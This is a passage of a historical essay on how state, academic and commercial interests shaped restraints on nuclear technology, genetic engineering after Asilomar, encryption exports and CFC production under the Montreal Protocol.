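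Private ownership gave outsiders more ways to intervene. A company needed a public hearing and a licence, and opponents could challenge the regulator's decisions in court. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, even though the companies waiting for them had invested heavily in their plants.

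### Stopping weapons tests

Governments could stop their own weapons tests without this procedure. By the late 1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had become a major public controversy. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations in Geneva at the end of October, and Britain did the same. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three countries tested a nuclear weapon for nearly three years.

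No treaty required this moratorium and no inspectors checked it. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories argued against a halt, but they worked for the government and could not overrule the president. State control had allowed both governments to stop testing quickly, but it also allowed either to resume just as quickly. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not do so then. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed testing two weeks after that.

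The treaty of August 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to end tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, lasted longer. Each could detect most such explosions from outside the others' territory, so they avoided the dispute over on-site inspections that had blocked a complete ban. Both superpowers continued to test underground for more than a quarter of a century, and France and China did not sign. Ownership cannot explain why the three states banned one kind of test and kept another, since they owned the weapons both before and after 1963. The ease of detection and the military value of further testing explain it better.

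### Selling reactors under safeguards

Civilian reactors needed a different kind of agreement, because governments wanted other countries to buy them. In December 1953 Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology and discourage its military use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the plan was also meant to draw attention away from weapons and help the United States shape the new world order. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 and, like the American commission, had to both promote nuclear energy and guard against its misuse.

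The IAEA's main tool is safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections to check that nobody has diverted civilian material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Treaty members could export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if safeguards applied to the material involved. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had warned in 1946 against relying on inspectors in this way.

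Commercial interests influenced the details of inspection. West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would leak their secrets, and that American and British competitors would have an advantage because the treaty did not require inspections in nuclear-armed states. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA to show that inspection was no great burden. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 protected commercial secrets and confined routine inspections to agreed points in declared facilities. Governments also had their own reasons to limit what foreign inspectors could see. Röhrlich observes that states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

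The IAEA could not punish violations itself. *Governing dual-use technologies* describes how it reports them to the United Nations Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. But the promise of nuclear technology gave countries a reason to join that a ban on weapons alone would not have offered.

### West Germany, Brazil and the suppliers

The prospect of sales also gave exporters a reason to interpret the rules leniently. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with plants to enrich uranium and to extract plutonium from used fuel. Enrichment and plutonium extraction can also produce material for bombs, and Brazil had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States refused to export either technology, although an American company, Westinghouse, was already building Brazil's first power reactor.

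The German builder, Kraftwerk Union, belonged to the electrical companies Siemens and AEG and needed export orders to keep its factories busy. Its offer was more attractive because it included technology that Westinghouse could not sell. Brazil's military rulers wanted a fuel supply that did not depend on Washington, which had put their contracts for American enrichment in doubt in 1974. Kraftwerk Union needed the consent of the West German government, which gave it because it wanted jobs and access to Brazilian uranium. When President Carter pressed West Germany to withdraw in 1977, the government kept the contract but promised not to export any more plutonium extraction plants.

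West Germany and Brazil agreed to IAEA inspection of the plants and of any that Brazil built with the same technology. Only one of the eight reactors has produced power, and the German enrichment method never became a practical source of fuel. Brazil's navy later enriched uranium with centrifuges in a secret programme. The sale is therefore stronger evidence that competition strained the export rules than that West Germany gave Brazil the means to make a bomb.

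In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common conditions of sale, so that none of them would win orders by asking for weaker controls. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the group, by then fifteen countries, published guidelines that listed the exports requiring safeguards and called for "restraint" in selling enrichment and plutonium extraction technology.

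The guidelines did not require a buyer to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. France and West Germany had opposed that condition, and the group adopted it only in 1992. The French state largely directed its country's nuclear industry, yet France had also agreed to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Both sales failed after American pressure. A state that competes for exports may behave much like a company. But the supplier governments could still reach agreement while their companies competed, because there were few suppliers and each government could stop a sale by refusing an export licence.

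### The centrifuge leak to Pakistan

Pakistan obtained its most important enrichment technology without buying a plant. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Their joint company, Urenco, had both state and private owners. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor for the Dutch side of the project. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he helped translate secret German centrifuge designs.

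After India's test, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of the designs and of the companies that made the parts, and soon led a government enrichment programme. Poor security at a private contractor made the theft easier. But Khan at first wanted to help his country match India's bomb rather than to make money, and Pakistan's government paid for the programme for the same reason.

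Governments in Europe and America also missed chances to stop Khan. Dutch officials had become suspicious by late 1975, and his employer moved him away from centrifuge work, but nobody arrested him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could watch him.

Profit mattered more in the next stage, when Khan's buyers ordered special steel, valves and electrical equipment from European companies. Several of these companies knew or could have guessed what the parts were for. Export control lists often covered complete centrifuges but not their components, so some sales were legal. From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He ran a state laboratory throughout those years, and historians still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew about the sales.

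## Genetic engineering from university moratorium to biotechnology industry, 1971–1986

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it each time it divides, and may also make the proteins that any added genes encode, such as human insulin.

American biologists developed genetic engineering in university laboratories, mostly on grants from public agencies and charities. At the time, no government had a monopoly on it and no company sold anything made with it. The biologists imposed the first restrictions on themselves, and investors began to fund its commercial use soon afterwards.

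### The postponed experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. The instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might escape and spread a cause of cancer.

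Pollack had no authority over Berg, who at first saw no real danger. But Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he told his laboratory to postpone the step, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. His group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube in October 1971 but never put the joined DNA into a living cell. When Mertz made more of it the next year, she destroyed it with steam.

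Because of this restraint, Berg's group lost the credit for being first to copy joined DNA in bacteria. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) left cut DNA with matching "sticky" ends, which made joining it far easier. Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a geneticist who worked down the hall from Berg, did this with the enzyme in 1973. Another of Berg's students, John Morrow, then worked with them to put frog DNA into bacteria, and Berg was upset to learn of it only afterwards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that the pause at Berg's laboratory gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

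### What the scientists halted in 1974

Boyer described the first results at a conference in June 1973. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to take charge, and he met six colleagues in April 1974. In July, the group and a few others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment.

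One kind gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other joined DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) or to the DNA of other viruses. The signatories asked only that scientists who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria weigh the matter carefully, so experiments like Morrow's could continue. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), they kept the list short partly so that others would accept it more easily.

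The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the end of February 1975. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg wrote that everyone observed it, although many scientists disliked it. Grace, who interviewed Berg and another signatory, David Baltimore, came to the same conclusion. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so the evidence is largely the word of people who took part. Some scientists gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss, a bacteriologist in Alabama, told colleagues in a 16-page memorandum that he was stopping experiments of the first kind he had already begun.

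### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. Berg chose the guests. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of their research, also paid most of the conference's costs. Sixteen journalists attended. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* notes that companies sent a few representatives.

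Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say, but the conference did not formally discuss it. One of the few non-scientists who had attended brought many of the leaders back 25 years later. They agreed that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers had narrowed the questions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

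Even on the narrow question of laboratory safety, the specialists disagreed for three days. Virologists and bacteriologists each suspected that the other group would get lighter rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions.

On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained that scientists and their universities might have to pay if an experiment hurt someone. He added that the Secretary of Labor, who was responsible for safety at work, might gain authority over their laboratories. These points were commonplace to a lawyer but frightened the audience. Berg recalled that afterwards hardly anyone thought they could leave without making a recommendation.

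The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' full statement. It recommended matching precautions to each experiment's estimated risk and not doing the most dangerous experiments. The day after the conference closed, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

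### Rules attached to grants

The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, an isolated one with low air pressure so that germs could not drift out. Scientists also had to use weakened strains of *E. coli* less likely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited work with DNA from certain dangerous germs or with the genes for certain toxins, and they banned any deliberate release of altered organisms.

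The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were a condition of funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that they first bound only research that the NIH supported, and that other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the scientists they funded. Congress did not have to pass a law, because the NIH could threaten to withhold money that few academic biologists could do without.

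A company funded by investors had no grant to lose. *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), in the Environmental Law Reporter, found that other laws did not fill the gap. The workplace safety law covered only "recognized hazards", and nobody knew whether recombinant DNA was hazardous. The new law on toxic substances exempted chemicals made for scientific experiments. The government also had the power to stop the spread of disease, but it could use that power broadly only if it first concluded that the research might make people ill.

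### The bills of 1977 and 1978

In the spring of 1977 a federal law seemed almost certain. The Carter administration backed S. 1217, a bill that would require public and private laboratories to have a licence and let the health department inspect them and penalise violations. Senator Dale Bumpers and Representative Richard Ottinger proposed harsher terms. Anyone who did the research would have to pay for any injury it caused, even if they were not at fault, and could patent the results only if they followed the guidelines and disclosed everything. Other members of Congress wanted a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risks.

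S. 1217 and a House bill, H.R. 11192, both cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Congress also took no action on a milder 1980 bill, which would only have required companies and others not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work.

Much of the opposition came from academic scientists, even though the bills would have made their commercial rivals follow rules that academics already followed. Cohen campaigned against legislation, as did the American Society for Microbiology and several universities. In a 1977 letter to a senator, quoted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". A law would have exposed academics to inspectors and fines, and it would have been harder for them to relax than guidelines that a committee of experts revised. Some scientists did want a federal law if it would override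 local ones, because they feared that rules would differ from town to town.

In an interview that Grace quotes, Berg later said the bills failed because the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of shares had made a ban look like "shooting yourself in the foot". The dates do not fit this well. Genentech started in April 1976, a year before Congress took up the bills, and first sold shares to the public in October 1980, long after the bills had failed. The promise of an industry may still have swayed some members of Congress, especially after Genentech made a human hormone in bacteria in late 1977.

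New evidence about the risk emerged four months before the Senate bill stalled in October 1977. That June, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ.

### Voluntary compliance and town ordinances

Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure that let them submit projects for review without giving up trade secrets. Berg thought that industry complied better than universities. Companies had more money for secure buildings, and he guessed that neighbours would have picketed a plant that ignored the rules. Baltimore also mentioned the threat of bad publicity. Their accounts are weak evidence that every company complied, because both men were university scientists describing companies from outside and no federal inspector checked.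 But they suggest that fear of publicity and of a future law could restrain a private firm.

Towns could go further because a local law binds everyone in the town. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, suspended some of the research. It appointed a board of citizens, most of them not scientists, which recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. In 1977 the city made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory. Several states and other towns also passed rules.

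The result was that the same experiment could fall under different rules depending on who paid for it and where it took place:

| Laboratory in 1978 | Status of the NIH guidelines | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory with an NIH grant | Condition of the grant | The NIH, by withholding money |
| Company in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Local law | The city |
| Company in a town without an ordinance | Voluntary | Nobody, unless the breach broke some other law |

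Funding conditions left a similar gap in later rules on dangerous pathogens.

### Stanford's patent

Commercial interest in the technique began before any of these rules. In May 1974 McElheny reported Morrow's frog experiment in the *New York Times* and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin for diabetics. He recalls in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that Niels Reimers, who managed the licensing of Stanford's inventions, said the article prompted him to approach Cohen.

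Cohen described the invention to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before the moratorium letter appeared with his and Boyer's names on it. Stanford applied for the patent that November, while the moratorium was in force, because its right to file would have expired before the Asilomar conference.

Morrow refused to sign away his claim to be an inventor. He asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mainly paid for, and said that other scientists must be able to use the method freely. Cohen replied that he would take no personal gain, and that it was better for a university to profit from publicly funded research than for companies to. In February 1975 Reimers warned a Stanford administrator how the patent application might look when the university was also telling scientists to "go slow". Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application. Robert Helling,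 a co-author who did, asked Cohen about it there, but Cohen would not discuss it.

Cohen later argued that the patent could make the research safer. In June 1976 he told a meeting at MIT that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines in return for permission to use the technique. This would have been a private form of licensing that reached companies the NIH could not. But the Patent Office did not issue the patent until December 1980, after the NIH had loosened its rules three times. Yi finds little sign that patents controlled how anyone used the technique in the commercial race of the late 1970s.

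In January 1977 the Patent Office offered faster decisions on recombinant DNA inventions to applicants who said they had followed the NIH guidelines. They did not have to comply where doing so might reveal a trade secret or prevent them from getting a patent. After complaints in Congress, the Patent Office suspended the offer in March, except for inventions that made the research safer.

### The race to clone insulin

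Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech in April 1976. The investment firm Kleiner Perkins put in $100,000. Genentech used the money to pay for work on the insulin gene in Boyer's laboratory at the university, which also depended on federal grants. Two academic groups were pursuing the same gene, one led by Howard Goodman at UCSF and the other by Walter Gilbert at Harvard.

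Goodman's group broke the guidelines. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in the group, began cloning the rat insulin gene with a plasmid called pBR322. He believed the NIH had cleared the plasmid for use, but the agency had approved it and not yet certified it, and the rules required both. The group discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones until early March, and eventually destroyed them.

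They then published a paper saying they had cloned the gene with a different plasmid, which the NIH had certified. They had finished that experiment only three weeks after the certification, and some people suspected they had not done it as described. The breach became public through a rumour and a journalist's questions rather than an inspection. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

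The breach is better evidence that the NIH had no way to check whether its rules were followed than that private companies ignore rules, because the group that broke them was a university group subject to the funding condition. A microbiologist at UCSF blamed capitalism for poisoning relations in the laboratories, and money may well have made the competition worse, but academics compete to be first even when there is nothing to sell.

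Genentech avoided the strictest guidelines by using a synthetic insulin gene. Those guidelines applied to natural DNA from humans and other animals, because a fragment might contain an unknown virus or a cancer gene. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he asked Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. The strict rules did not apply to a synthetic gene, because its makers knew everything that was in it.

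The team first tried the method on a simpler hormone, somatostatin, and announced its success in December 1977. In September 1978 they used bacteria to make human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with Genentech. Riggs said later that the controversy had influenced the change of plan, and Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have won. The company's way around the rules also removed the danger they were meant to prevent. The guidelines did not legally bind a private company, but they still changed how Genentech did its research, probably because its founder and partners worked in institutions that had to follow them.

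### Falling estimates of risk

The NIH made its first substantial relaxation of the guidelines at the end of 1978. By then biologists had discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out. A stray animal gene was therefore unlikely to work in a bacterium, which made many of the accidents imagined in 1975 less plausible.

In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment level for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of the research, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with that strain from the guidelines. Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The advisory committee rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982 and voted to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

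Yi attributes this relaxation partly to political pressure for deregulation and private ownership. The industry benefited, and the scientists who advised the NIH had an interest in fewer restrictions on themselves. Berg, Watson and Pollack all remarked that researchers readily believed their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. At the end of 1978 the government added 14 members to the NIH's advisory committee, six of them not biologists, which reduced insiders' influence over its later decisions.

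Even so, the rules would probably have loosened without an industry, because the estimate of risk was falling. Academic laboratories bore most of the burden of the guidelines and had wanted lighter ones since Asilomar. The later record also supports the scientists who were least worried. Berg wrote in 2004 that researchers had done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health.

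### The framework of 1986

Companies came under federal control mainly when they had a product to sell. The law already required the Food and Drug Administration to approve any new drug, so Eli Lilly could not market the new insulin until the agency approved it in 1982.

In June 1986, the White House extended this approach to the whole industry with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The White House concluded that existing laws were mostly sufficient and that regulators should judge a product by its use and risks, whatever technique had produced it. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate medicines and food, the Department of Agriculture crops and livestock, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes meant for release into the environment. The NIH guidelines still covered research.

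The agencies did not always cooperate. By early 1990, Fredrickson notes, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the committee the government had set up in 1986 to coordinate them. But a company could not sell a drug without the regulator's approval, and its investors would earn nothing from the drug until then. The profit motive therefore made licensing at the point of sale easier to enforce than rules on private research would have been.

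### Berg's doubts about a second Asilomar

Berg came to believe that Asilomar had worked partly because it came early. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, which Grace quotes, he urged scientists at publicly funded institutions to agree with the public on regulation as soon as possible. Once company scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late", he wrote. His claim is about who dominates a field, so the presence of a few commercial interests in 1975 does not refute it. In 2004 he had also given reasons unrelated to who employed the scientists. They had raised the alarm themselves, they had acted before a permanent opposition formed, and the question was one of safety rather than of religious or ethical values.

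Scientists' employment might plausibly matter. A university scientist who secretly did a forbidden experiment in 1974 would have gained little, because academic credit comes from publishing and a paper would have revealed the breach. A company can earn money from a result it never publishes. Its scientists also cannot promise that the company will stop its research.

Yi's evidence suggests that some of the people involved in the moratorium and Asilomar had commercial interests. Cohen and Boyer signed the moratorium letter while Stanford was preparing their patent application, and Boyer was thinking about making insulin as early as 1974. Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, sent someone to the conference. The moratorium held despite these interests, but it barely threatened them, because Stanford could file its application during the pause and the letter did not forbid putting an animal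 hormone gene into bacteria. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a company would stop work on its main product.

The field's small size is another possible explanation. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus would by then be far harder to reach, because there were many more scientists and competition was more intense, made worse by commercial pressure. The field grew as it became commercial, so we cannot tell from its history which change mattered more.

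The delay also required little sacrifice from scientists, who gave up two kinds of experiment for seven months and had plenty of other work to do. Grace points out that a complete halt would have been a vast sacrifice, and that the moratorium is probably not very informative about whether scientists would have accepted one. Fear of legislation and lawsuits also pushed scientists towards a rule, and would push a company in the same direction.

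In 1939 Szilard failed to persuade nuclear physicists to delay publication, though they, like the biologists of 1974, were academics in a small field. The French team, who thought a bomb was far off and feared their rivals, refused. The biologists believed the danger might be immediate, and they were giving up less. Academic employment therefore cannot explain why only the biologists' pause held.

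Berg may be right about companies, since a halt costs more when wages and investors' returns depend on the work. That was true of most leading AI developers when a pause was called for in 2023. In 1975 no company earned anything from recombinant DNA, so the moratorium did not test his claim.

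## Commercial industries and international controls, 1975–2001

A fair test of Berg's warning has to use industries that already had sales to lose. Governments tried to restrict several such industries in the last quarter of the twentieth century, including encryption, refrigerants, bulk chemicals and drugs. Companies fought some of these controls and lobbied for others, depending largely on whether a rule would lose them customers or win them new ones.

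### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s, the United States government had a near-monopoly on cryptography, the science of codes. Most of the knowledge was held by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Meanwhile, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Vermeer notes that they had grants from another federal agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF).

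The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF) to stop funding cryptography research. In 1975 a scientist with an NSF grant asked whether the law allowed only the NSA to fund such research. The NSF's lawyers found nothing to support the idea (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Two years later the NSF agreed to show the NSA its grant proposals on cryptography, but said it would not accept objections without reasons.

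In 1980 Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA public-key encryption, applied to the NSF for a grant. The NSA offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography, which would have let it review every grant proposal to see whether the work should be secret. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that the White House decided both agencies should keep funding this research. Public money gave the state less control than it might have, because scientists could apply to a second agency with different aims.

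The government's other powers worked no better. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the organisers of an engineering conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break the law on arms exports, but the conference went ahead. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated claims that the agency was harassing researchers and found that the employee had written on his own initiative. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, but lifted both in 1978 after protests.

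The NSA would have liked new work on cryptography to be secret automatically, like nuclear information under the Atomic Energy Act. It hoped that a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, would recommend legal restraints. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, and proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain its objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Authors would not have to take part or comply. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

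By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, both of which it resolved with the authors. The scheme was still running in 1996. Wallerstein thinks cryptography papers were unusually easy to review, because a few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 a year and the agency understood the subject. As in molecular biology at the time of Asilomar, the field was small and scientists gave up little by accepting restraint. Because the NSA rarely asked for changes, the arrangement never tested whether academics would suppress an important discovery.

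### Encryption exports

The government had more power over companies, because it could stop them selling abroad. The law treated encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence for each sale and had to name the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that these rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law restricted it. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product was expensive. For some years, companies therefore tended to sell the weaker, exportable version to everyone.

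The main dispute was over the length of the key, the string of bits that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the key had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could find such a key in about a month. At the same speed, finding a 56-bit DES key would have taken nearly 5,500 years, although a government could afford much faster machines.

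In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used the DES cipher, which would have made wiretapping harder. The government responded in 1993 with the Clipper chip. The chip used an 80-bit cipher, but federal agencies would hold the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen to calls. Nearly everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted it in 1994 as a voluntary standard, but few customers wanted it.

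As trade moved onto the internet, more industries needed encryption that outsiders could not break. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the US government relaxed its controls for one group of customers after another. In 1997 it allowed exports of any key length for financial transactions, and in 1998 it extended similar treatment to insurers, health companies and online merchants. From January 2000, after a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to any customer except foreign governments and buyers in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

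Lobbying by software companies was one reason the government relaxed its export controls on encryption. By 1999 a bill to free exports had gone through five House committees, though two had made it much more restrictive. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change that September, wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. The government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software to save money, and companies would not build strong encryption into that software unless they could export it.

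Profit was only part of the reason the export rules on encryption collapsed. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and brought no charges. MIT's university press meanwhile published the program's code as a book, and the government did not challenge its right to publish. By the late 1990s, loose groups of programmers around the world were writing open-source software, which anyone could copy and change. These groups were harder to control than a state laboratory or a company, because the rules depended on having a manufacturer that officials could hold responsible, and the groups had none.

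The state gave up the export rules that hurt the most customers but kept those that mattered most to its intelligence agencies. Among the remaining controls, the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists technical reviews before sale, reports afterwards, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments and armed forces. Diffie and Landau point out that the looser rules did not cover products for protecting national communications networks, the main target of American eavesdropping.

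Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports. But Vermeer similarly concludes that the older policy very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption, that determined users could still get it, that American firms probably lost sales to foreign ones, and that security suffered at home. Vermeer puts much of the blame on officials who stopped consulting the industry after their early agreement with the academics.

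### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, had nearly a quarter of the world's manufacturing capacity. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. For the next decade it argued that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation.

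Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace how DuPont changed its position on CFCs. American consumers turned against aerosols in 1975 and a federal ban followed, which left CFC factories with too much capacity. Real CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were either toxic or expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes in the early 1980s.

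In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone. Company staff who dealt with Washington also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 DuPont announced it would support international limits on CFCs.

A CFC rule that applied only in the United States would have shifted sales to European producers, as the aerosol ban had done, while an international rule would create a market for substitutes, which had none. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. Most buyers of products containing CFCs would hardly notice the increase. For example, using invented figures, if a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at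 eight times the price would add $14, or less than 3%, to its cost.

It also helped that fewer than six companies dominated production. Each planned to specialise in a few of the new compounds, which would limit competition between them. The European producers suspected that DuPont had a secret technical lead, but they shared DuPont's long-term interest and reluctantly accepted limits. Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not compete in the new markets.

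The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. It also required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that did not join, so a producer could not escape the limit by moving to one of those countries and selling back to its old customers. American software companies had no such protection, and they lost customers to foreign rivals that did not face the same export controls. This difference probably explains much of why software companies fought their controls and CFC producers came to accept theirs.

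Early in 1988 DuPont told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Then a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and less than a week later DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that the company had already turned towards substitutes in 1986, so the 1988 decision only brought the change forward.

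The expected profits were also less secure than they had looked. Congress taxed some of the gains from scarcer CFCs and scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute. Electronics companies switched to cleaning methods that needed no similar chemical.

In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to help developing countries pay for the change. Falkner (2005) regards the original 1987 Protocol as only a partial solution, which later revisions transformed. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

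Historians disagree about whether the substitutes made the treaty possible or resulted from it. Pielke stresses in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, argued in a reply published by Grist (2011) that the advances that proved the substitutes viable all came after the political decision to cut CFCs by half. In his view, companies made those advances because they expected the restrictions.

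Patent records support Parson. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) compared CFC substitutes with molecules that have similar uses but no connection with ozone, and found that the Protocol increased research on alternatives. In an earlier version of the paper, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% after the treaty relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%.

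The two accounts can be reconciled. By 1980 DuPont knew which molecules might work, but it had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on producing them while CFCs remained legal and cheap. Pielke accepts that the threat of regulation helped motivate the search for substitutes. A government that waits for companies to perfect a substitute may therefore wait a long time, but it would probably struggle to pass a ban if nobody could imagine a substitute.

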